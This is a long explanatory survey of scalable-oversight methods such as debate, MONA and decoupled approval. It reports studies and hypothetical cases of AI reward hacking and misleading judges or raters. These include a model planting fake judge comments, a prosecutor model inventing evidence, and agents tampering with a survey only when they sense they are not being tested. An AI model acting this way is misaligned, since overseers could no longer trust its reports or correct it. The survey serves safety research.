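*Amplification* assumes that a person who can't answer a question directly can still break it into easier ones. To decide whether to place an order, the manager might ask whether the office needs the goods, whether the price is fair, and whether the supplier is reliable. Copies of the assistant answer these questions, splitting them further if necessary, and the manager combines the answers into a verdict. The assistant then learns to give that verdict directly, so the manager has better helpers for harder questions. To save human time, other models learn to imitate the manager's part of the work.

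The helpers address the informed oversight problem because they have read the same contracts as the agent. In the basic version, they also learn by imitating the combined answers, so they aren't rewarded for persuading the manager. But someone still has to ask the right question. If the manager never asks whether the supplier is about to close, the helpers may never mention it. Irving and colleagues note that when a great many questions could be relevant, it may be impossible for any human to find a revealing one. Debate gives that task to an opponent with an incentive to do it well.

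### The debate game

Suppose the question is what the purchasing assistant should do next. Two models, usually copies of the same one, play the following game.

1. Both models see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A judge reads the debate and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
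5. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. Training reinforces whatever helped each side win.

An agent that takes many actions needs one debate per action during training. Afterwards it can skip the argument and simply give its answer.

For example, Alice proposes running a script to tidy up the survey files. Bob replies that line 40 of the script adds 10 points to every score. Alice answers that line 40 runs only in test mode, and Bob points out that line 3 switches test mode on. The manager now only has to check two lines instead of the whole script. Bob gains by exposing the change to the scores, so Alice does better by proposing something he can't fault.

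Debate relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it runs. The opponent could then easily notice a deliberate lie, but might still find it hard to prove to the judge.

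Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. If the manager can compare any two suppliers, a debate with two statements is enough to find the best of 1,000. The first debater names a supplier, and Bob wins if he names a better one. Amplification would need about ten levels of pairwise comparisons.

### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

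| Arrangement | Problems the judge can settle | Comparable training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | P: it can work out the answer quickly | Imitating examples |
| One model supplies an answer and evidence | NP: it can check the evidence quickly | Reinforcement learning with one agent |
| Two models argue over many turns | PSPACE: a computer could find the answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took | Self-play |

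Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but Alice says there are seven. Asked to split her total, she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second half, which contains only two. Alice splits that half into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second count. Two more splits leave Alice claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check that 15 is 3 times 5. With a million numbers, the debate would need about 20 splits.

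The theorem assumes optimal play. Bob must always find the half that contains the error, however much computation that takes, and the judge must never make a mistake about the final step. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Chance also makes it harder to debate what an action will lead to. The same halving method can check a long simulation if each step has only one possible result. If the steps are random, Alice can choose a lucky result every time. Ten independent events with a 50% chance each are individually plausible, but the chance of all ten happening is 1 in 1,024, and Bob can't point to any single step as false. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

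### Debating an action before taking it

If the debate ends before anyone runs the script, the script's effects can't change the verdict, so debate meets the condition for hypothetical judgement. If debaters are rewarded for each debate separately, debate is also myopic across actions. But within a debate, the final verdict determines the reward for earlier statements, so a debater can still plan a series of statements that together mislead the judge, with only the opponent to prevent it.

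The judge still has to read what the debaters write, and debate trains two models to make that text as persuasive as possible. Irving and colleagues admit that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to take control of a person's mind, so they recommend short statements, which give the opponent time to expose an attempt at manipulation. The software is also a weak point, because a debater that broke into it could record a win for both sides, leaving the opponent no incentive to object.

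Bob can safely cite how a supplier handled last year's orders, because today's proposal can't have changed that, although an earlier action may have falsified the records. But if the debate takes place after the order is placed and Bob cites its delivery report, the order's effects can again influence the score.

Honest debaters may also have other aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules and tell the truth while using the transcript to leak information.

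### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and colleagues tried the game with human debaters and judges. In their 2020 report, which BlueDot's *Debate Update* presents in audio form, they said they had fixed several problems but could not fix *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They thought this problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

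*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses large numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of x. A quick test tells both debaters that x isn't prime, so they know at least one of her claims about the ranges is false. To show which, Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

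The judge has no good policy when Bob can't locate a flaw in Alice's argument. Ruling for Alice rewards obfuscation, but letting Bob win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere allows him to defeat any true argument that is too long to check.

In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim, and Bob, the estimator, states the probability that it is true.
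2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice earns points when Bob's later estimates or the human's final verdict differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named. Bob loses whatever she gains. Alice also gets an initial reward that is higher if Bob's first estimate favours her answer.

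Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which one it is. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one at random and says 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is 0. Bob can also say he is certain that one of the ten is false, so her overall claim gets a low probability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't reliably beat, using at most a bounded factor more computation than she does. That factor includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten. The method is therefore practical only if each claim splits into very few subclaims.

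Honest provers need a further condition, because Bob could also give low probabilities to the parts of a true argument. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 for this argument. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to hold has a ρ of 10, because the risks of error in each step can add up.

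With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover who can answer all of them is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). This guarantee can be tiny for the claims that matter most in oversight. For example, the claim that no line of a script touches the survey depends on every line. If the script has 1,024 lines and Alice keeps splitting it in half, ρ is 2 and d is 10, so the guaranteed reward is 1/2,048.

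The method rejects a true claim that has no stable argument, so its usefulness depends on stability. Bob can defeat a false argument without stability. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three researchers, who have since become co-authors, found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long stories. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, the prover hardly changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, though they also list the small models and limited computing power among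 the likely causes. Their debates were too shallow to test obfuscation, so the result is weak evidence against the method.

### Judges who can see the evidence

In the earliest experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two players could see the whole image, and each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely. They then took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels chosen in the debate. Debate accuracy fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance.

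Later experiments used language. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design, in which a judge answers questions about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading it. The debaters have read the story and can show the judge verified quotations. The standard comparison is *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that AI judges were 48% accurate without help and 76% accurate with debate, while human judges improved from 60% to 88%.

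Much of that gain could come from the quotations, which gave the judges evidence they had lacked. An overseer who can read a whole proposal may still not understand it, and debate has helped less in such cases. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, tested debate on mathematics, code and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently improve on the judge answering alone.

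Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a possible reason for the mixed results. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The judge's score, which counts correct and incorrect solutions equally, rose by about 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three pairs of models but barely changed for two others (+1.4 and −0.2). Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them, though with only five pairs this explanation is still a hypothesis. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same team added mathematics problems and reported that the judge has to be above a certain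 level of ability for debate to help.

Human judges may benefit more consistently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific development, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Guessing would give 50%, so these judges were still often wrong. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

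The AI judges in that study gave mixed results. In one condition, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) had found AI judges more accurate than people at assessing claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. After debates, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

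### Training models to debate

These experiments mostly test whether debate helps a judge choose an answer. To be useful as a training method, debate must also keep helping the judge as the debaters learn what persuades that judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. It tested this with questions about stories hidden from the judge.

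Training can also make the judge worse. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The proposer solved more problems than one trained without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution at first and attacked it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer probably kept improving because the judge was still slightly more likely to accept better solutions. These results come from a single run of each method.

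The strongest evidence for debate as a training method comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Neither version used the correct answers for training.

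Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. She inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
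|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, and an overseer of harder tasks wouldn't have the correct answers needed to stop at the peak. The lasting accuracy is therefore the more useful result, and it shows that a critic can protect a judge from persuasion, at least in mathematics. However, these tasks, like the word problems used to test process supervision, contained nothing for the model to tamper with.

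The benefit also depended on strict limits for Bob. When he had no word limit, he won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with text, so Kenton and colleagues restricted him to 50 to 150 words. One prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded only for defeating Alice, and by late in training he rarely conceded. When the judge was much weaker, he invented quotations and errors. Letting Alice reply made that judge more reliable, although her replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

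Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to keep learning. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the best. Improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both, and longer debates made the judge harder to exploit. But in preliminary runs with real training, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than having none. The results may differ because picking the best of many responses can find only tricks the model already uses, while training can develop new ones that a fixed critic can't answer.

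Kenton and colleagues also ran an experiment on the problem of informed oversight. They first trained Bob with the correct answers, and he became reasonably good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When they then rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

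## Which ways of influencing the overseer remain

An agent can still influence its overseer even when every score comes from judging hypothetical actions. A proposal can mislead the person who reads it, although a critic can help the overseer spot a bad one. The actions the agent carries out can also change the people who judge it later, and developers may choose between trained systems by their real results. A system may also have aims that its training never rewarded, or it may recognize when a question is hypothetical and act differently when the decision is real.

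### Proposals that mislead

An overseer has to read a proposal to score it, so the wording can always affect the score. If the overseer sometimes accepts false claims, training makes such claims more common, even if nobody ever acts on them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model usually learns to predict people's judgements, and a language model then learns to get high scores from it. In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs, and the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people checking programs mostly tried a few simple tests. Raters had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

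| Task and source of the reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate before training | Error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training made the models more convincing but hardly more accurate. In the first row's experiment, raters approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models invented quotations or picked misleading ones, and their programs were harder to read.

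These numbers are a poor guide to ordinary training, because the story experiments had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The language model saw only the opening of each story, which in about 86 to 88% of cases was too little to answer the question. It could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but had almost no way to learn to answer correctly.

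Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the hacking did not return, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the human study or the other two experiments, but they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and they note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings.

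The story experiments resemble one situation that matters for oversight, in which a manager approves an order without reading 3,000 pages of contracts and so judges an argument without the facts behind it. However, the purchasing assistant has read the contracts, whereas Wen and colleagues' model had not read the stories.

In a later experiment, the model did have the facts. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the shopping chatbots they had trained on customers' immediate ratings in their work on simulated hindsight. In each test, a customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product.

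| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The data didn't say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, the product data supported 73% of these claims before training and 39% afterwards. The researchers measured the chatbot's private estimates with multiple-choice questions. The results suggest that training made the chatbot less likely to report its estimates truthfully, rather than making the estimates themselves less accurate. The habit may also spread beyond shopping, since Liang and colleagues found that a chatbot trained this way on shopping alone did worse on a general test of truthfulness. Language models played the customers during training, so these results depend partly on how well those models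 imitate people.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded a model directly for persuasion. The model played the prosecutor in criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and a larger model played a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to speak. Its reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's estimated probability of convicting.

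A sceptical juror started at 10%, and the smaller of the two main prosecutors raised the average to 59% before training and 96% after 100 training steps. Over that training, the evidence it invented rose from about one piece per case to more than six. In the case of a man on trial for a killing during a ghost scare in 1804, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

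Keeping actions hypothetical gives no protection in this game, because nothing in it has any effect outside the conversation. The game is an extreme case, because an ordinary overseer is supposed to reward good proposals, not changes of mind. But an overseer who can't check a proposal may reward whatever is most convincing.

Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so lying wasn't the only way to win, but the reward didn't distinguish between the two. Asking the agent whether its claims are true may not help much. As training went on, the prosecutor's made-up claims became more obvious, but the prosecutor became worse at recognising them, especially when Wei and colleagues asked in the middle of a trial. The most effective approach combined guidance on acceptable methods, training on honest examples and a penalty for dishonest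 ones. Teaching the model to detect made-up claims did not reliably make it more honest.

Another promising defence is to show the overseer both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest when people saw only reasons for the answer and lowest when they saw its merits and faults. This fits the finding that a critic can keep a judge reliable for longer, but a critic doesn't help if neither side can locate the fault, as with obfuscated arguments. Designers can also keep each step small, which leaves less room for a misleading argument.

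### Overseers who change over time

Suppose the purchasing assistant buys a coffee machine that the manager loves, and the manager grows fond of the supplier. This fondness doesn't raise the first order's score, because the manager scored the order before the machine arrived. But when the assistant later proposes another order from the same supplier, the manager rates it more generously, and training reinforces buying from that supplier.

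The coffee machine had an *effect* on the manager. Training creates an *incentive* for such an effect only if the change in the manager raises the score that reinforces the original order. Myopic training and decoupling are meant to remove the incentive, but not the effect. Removing the incentive is still an improvement because an accidental effect might shift the manager's standards in any direction, while an incentive consistently shifts them towards giving higher scores.

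*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this improvement can be fragile. An algorithm causes "auto-induced distributional shift" when its behaviour changes the data it later receives. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning its readers' tastes or by making their tastes more predictable. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it with enough training. An incentive whose reward comes only later normally stays hidden if the learner is short-sighted.

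One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. In office terms, the assistant either works on an order or flatters the manager at each step. Flattery lowers the current score by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1.

| Previous step | Score for working now | Score for flattering now |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | −0.5 | −1 |
| Flattered | 0.5 | 0 |

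Working always earns a higher immediate score than flattering, so a short-sighted assistant should always work. But over time, an assistant that always works averages −0.5, while one that always flatters averages 0. An assistant trained with an ordinary policy gradient and a discount factor of 0 learned to work, as intended.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still short-sighted, but large populations often learned to flatter. The selection step compared the learners' scores, and flatterers scored higher because of their earlier flattery, even though no learner received credit for this later benefit.

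This can happen quickly. Suppose one of 20 assistants flatters, and flatterers always rank highest. If each round replaces the bottom four with one copy of each of the top four, the number of flatterers goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16, and all 20 are flatterers after six rounds.

A short-sighted learner can go wrong even without this outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 settled into the equivalent of flattering 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so the high scores caused by earlier flattery tended to arrive while it was flattering again. Decoupled Q-learning without its correction fails for a similar reason.

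In a simulated news service, selecting recommenders by accuracy made their accuracy improve sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues built such changes into the simulation, so it shows that selection can speed them up but not how often this happens in real services.

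They also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. In the office example, each assistant would keep changing managers, so its flattery would benefit whichever assistant came next. Context swapping reduced flattery nearly to the normal level in the simple tests, although flattery still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and very frequent selection. The remedy didn't work well in the simulated news service.

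A simpler protection is to have proposals scored by people who never deal with the agent, or by a fixed model of the manager's earlier judgements. A fixed model won't drift, but it also won't reflect later improvements in the manager's judgement. Krueger and colleagues point out that people's preferences often change for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument, so it is often better for a system to have no incentive to change preferences than to have an incentive to preserve them.

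### Choosing between trained systems

Developers usually train several versions of a system with different settings and keep the one that does best. If they compare the versions by their real outcomes, those outcomes influence which system they keep, even though hypothetical evaluation had kept them out of training.

Suppose a company trains 20 purchasing assistants using only the manager's judgement of proposals, and each has a 5% chance of accidentally learning to alter the survey. The company has a 5% chance of getting an assistant that tampers if it picks one at random, but about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) if it picks the one with the best survey results, because a single tampering assistant will beat all the honest ones.

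The same thing can happen with a counterfactual oracle. Its training rewards only forecasts that nobody reads, so it gets no reward for causing a crash. But if a bank trains several oracles and keeps the one whose public forecasts are most accurate, the bank will favour an oracle that happens to forecast a price of 20 and thereby starts a panic that drives the price to 20.

Developers can also reintroduce outcomes when they choose how far ahead an agent should look. In *MONA*'s grid world with the blocked camera, the DeepMind team added random errors to the overseer's approval. Agents with short optimisation horizons then did the task less reliably, and agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. But a developer who chose the horizon by recorded reward would pick a longer one, since blocking the camera earns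 more. Using recorded reward to choose between MONA and ordinary training would cause the same problem, because the ordinary agents in the programming task scored higher but wrote worse programs. In its language model experiments, the team chose settings that worked for both methods and did not tune them to a particular measure.

However, choosing once from a small group exerts limited selection pressure. Picking the best of 20 versions makes a rare flaw at most 20 times as likely, so if one training run in a million produces an assistant that tampers, the chance of deploying one is at most 1 in 50,000. Population-based training is more dangerous because it selects repeatedly and trains the survivors further.

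Developers can also use a tampering detector to decide whether to deploy a system, as Uesato and colleagues suggest, without making it part of the reward. The agent then gets no reward for fooling the detector, whereas it did in their experiment with a detector-based penalty. If 5% of assistants tamper, and a detector catches 90% of those and raises no false alarms, only about 0.5% of the assistants that pass will tamper.

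This works much less well if the training method nearly always produces assistants that tamper. If 99% of assistants tamper and the company keeps training new ones until one passes, the one that passes still has about a 91% chance of tampering. A company that has to retrain many times before an assistant passes should therefore suspect its training method. Uesato and colleagues also warn that an agent might tamper openly early in training and later learn to avoid detection, so that the problem appears to have gone away.

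### Aims that training did not reward

Training reinforces actions regardless of the reasons behind them. Suppose three purchasing assistants propose the same sound orders. The first wants to keep the office supplied, the second wants to please the manager, and the third wants a larger budget to spend on something else. As long as their proposals match, they get the same scores, and training does not favour the first. The difference in their motives would show only when the third got its larger budget.

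*MONA*'s theorem covers what training incentivises an agent to do. The paper accepts that a model may still carry out reward hacks that its training didn't encourage, particularly if developers succeed in giving it a "character". Language models also keep habits from earlier training. The loan model, for example, avoided mentioning nationality even though the reward favoured mentioning it.

Uesato and colleagues' theory of decoupled approval similarly leaves open whether an agent could still try to tamper in new situations after checks had prevented tampering throughout training.

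Narrow training can have wider effects. After learning to win trials, Wei and colleagues' models also invented more claims when they tried to persuade someone to view a house or follow nutrition advice, two tasks they had not trained on. This looks more like a habit than an aim. The o3 snapshots that broke promises depending on what they believed the grader rewarded come closer to having an aim. But in both cases training had rewarded something similar, so neither shows a model developing an aim that its training never rewarded.

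Training can sometimes remove existing unwanted behaviour, as MONA did with the agent that always blocked the camera. This worked because the agent kept blocking the camera during training, so the behaviour could be given a lower score. If an assistant waited for a larger budget before misbehaving, there would be no misbehaviour during training to correct.

Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, has suggested that an agent's goals will be largely settled by the time it is smart enough to understand how its developers train it. He compares this with people, whose goals mostly didn't change when they learned about evolution, but calls the argument very speculative. If he is right, what early training rewards matters a great deal, and a later switch to judging hypothetical actions might come too late to change the agent's goals.

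### Answering one way and acting another

An overseer who judges hypothetical actions learns what the agent proposes when someone will judge the proposal. This is useful only if the agent would do the same thing when nobody will judge it.

Decoupled approval addresses this by drawing the query and the executed action from the same policy in the same state. Whatever the agent learns about answering queries then applies to its actions too. If something in the situation reveals which is which, the policy can split in two:

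π(k | s, question) and π(a | s, real decision)

Training directly adjusts only the agent's policy for answering questions about hypothetical actions. Its policy for executed actions changes only as far as the network carries over what it learns from those questions. In a simple example from Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent trained with evolution strategies behaved honestly in a simulation that its supervisor checked and then exploited the real task.

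Random selection helps if the system decides whether to review a proposal only after making it, as in Christiano's challenge game. The agent can't tell from the situation whether it will be reviewed, because the reviewed cases are ordinary ones. This protection disappears if developers write special test questions, run the agent in an artificial environment, or stop reviewing its decisions after release.

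Even an imperfect clue about whether a case is a test can be very useful to an agent. Suppose some detail, such as an implausible supplier name, appears in 90% of tests and 5% of real cases. If an assistant alters the survey whenever this detail is missing, its developers would estimate from the tests that it tampers 10% of the time, when it would tamper in 95% of real cases.

If an agent suspects it is being tested just as often during real work as during tests, the suspicion doesn't help it tell the two apart, however frequent it is. But if the suspicion is more common in tests, developers can't assume that good behaviour in a staged test will carry over to real use.

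The best remedy is to take the questions from real work after the agent has committed to an answer, and to keep doing this after release. This is practical for an order that can wait an hour, but less so for a conversation or a fast-moving computer task. It also doesn't stop an agent from waiting for a rare opportunity, which random review would probably miss.

The table below shows how far each method deals with the five kinds of influence during training. "Narrowed" means the method removes some of the opportunity or reward for the influence.

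| Method | Misleading proposals | Actions that change the overseer | Selection by real results | Aims that training did not reward | Telling questions from real decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge game | Narrowed: a challenger and helpers look for faults | Narrowed: later scores earn no credit | Open: developers can still compare results | Open: scores don't reveal motives | Narrowed: review starts after the proposal |
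| Counterfactual oracle | Closed: a fixed formula scores the forecast | Narrowed: public forecasts earn no reward | Open: users may keep whichever oracle proves right | Open: it may still care about its readers' reactions | Narrowed: erasure comes after the answer |
| Decoupled approval | Open: the overseer reads the query unaided | Narrowed: equal changes cancel, but self-aggrandising actions remain | Open: real tampering can win a comparison | Open: the proofs don't cover new situations | Narrowed: one policy makes both choices |
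| MONA | Narrowed: a single step leaves less room | Narrowed: later scores earn no credit | Open: hacks can look like better performance | Open: it corrects only what appears in training | Narrowed: training scores the executed action |
| Simulated outcomes with a fixed rater | Narrowed: outcomes expose false promises | Closed: the rater stays the same | Open: developers may prefer whatever sells | Open: good ratings can have many motives | Open: simulated users may look artificial |
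| Process supervision, Karnofsky's version | Narrowed: an auditor has time to investigate | Narrowed: consequences earn no credit | Open: developers still see the consequences | Open: the system may plan beyond the audit | Narrowed: the pause comes after the proposal |
| Debate before execution | Narrowed: an opponent can expose some errors | Narrowed: each debate has its own reward | Open: developers can still compare results | Open: both debaters may share an aim | Open: a debate looks unlike ordinary work |

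## What the method costs in capability

An action's real results often show that it was better or worse than anyone expected. An agent in ordinary training learns from this automatically, but an agent trained on hypothetical actions doesn't. The *capability cost* is the useful performance lost as a result. It has four main sources: the overseer doesn't recognise some good actions, results that nobody has seen are hard to judge, labelling takes effort, and the overseer scores actions as if the agent will follow up better than it does.

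### Good moves that look bad

In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players, who recognized it as brilliant only after the game. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its training rewarded winning, regardless of how the moves looked. *MONA* acknowledges that its method would make Move 37 difficult, if not impossible, to achieve, because an overseer who mistook the move for a blunder would give it a low score.

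A simple calculation gives a sense of the loss. Suppose the purchasing assistant can think of n possible orders, whose true values follow a bell curve. With perfect data on outcomes, training would pick the best one. The manager instead picks the one that looks best, and the manager's judgement has a correlation of ρ with true value. The average gain over a random order is then

ρ · m(n)

where m(n) is the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. The gains below are in standard deviations.

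| Orders considered | Gain with perfect outcome data | Gain with a judgement that correlates 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

When choosing among 100 orders, the manager does about as well as someone with perfect data choosing among six of them, but picks the best order only about one time in ten. The gap widens as the number of orders grows, so an agent that is good at coming up with ideas loses the most. For the manager to do as well as someone with perfect data choosing among 100 orders, the assistant would have to offer about two million.

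The calculation assumes that the manager judges extraordinary orders as reliably as ordinary ones, and Move 37 suggests that people don't. Explanations could narrow the gap. The *MONA* blog post suggests that an agent might invent a new strategy and explain to people why it would work, or gain an advantage from speed and scale without using any strategy that people find strange. Overseers can also learn from past cases. A Go expert who has studied Move 37 might approve of a similar move in a later game, but this kind of learning can't help until someone has played such a move.

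### Judging results that nobody has seen

The manager's correlation of 0.5 would be hard to reach for some kinds of action. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a person would find it unnatural to score the commands sent to each of a robot's motors, but could more easily score the places the robot proposes to go. Larger actions are easier to judge, but they leave more room for harm, because one approved instruction can set off a long series of small steps that includes tampering.

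Rohin Shah, *MONA*'s senior author, favoured fairly large steps when a reader of the blog post asked about agents that use computers. He suggested letting the agent take perhaps 100 actions per step if each action is a single click. He also doubted that an overseer's occasional mistakes would make such an agent useless, since an overseer who approves a wrong click can see the history at the next step and approve going back. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient, and took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

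### The price of a label

Outcomes are often easy to check, even when they reveal little about what went right. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) call reinforcement learning from outcomes the dominant way to turn small open models into specialised agents. Their main benchmark is AppWorld, a collection of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The agent writes and runs code for dozens of turns, and then a set of tests checks the result. The agent earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

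Their training method compares several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when all of them succeed or all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a hard task 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Outcome training therefore wastes a lot of work on hard tasks, but computers do all of that work. If each attempt takes 40 steps, scoring every step of 32 attempts requires 1,280 judgements. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 21 hours for one task.

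Each of those judgements teaches the agent more than a final pass or fail, so the agent may need less feedback. Uesato and colleagues point to earlier systems that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, with help from unlabelled experience. An overseer can also rate all the options about equally when the choice hardly matters, which directs the agent's attention to the choices that do. For long tasks, though, developers would probably still need a model that predicts the overseer's scores, and an agent can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

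### Follow-up that never comes

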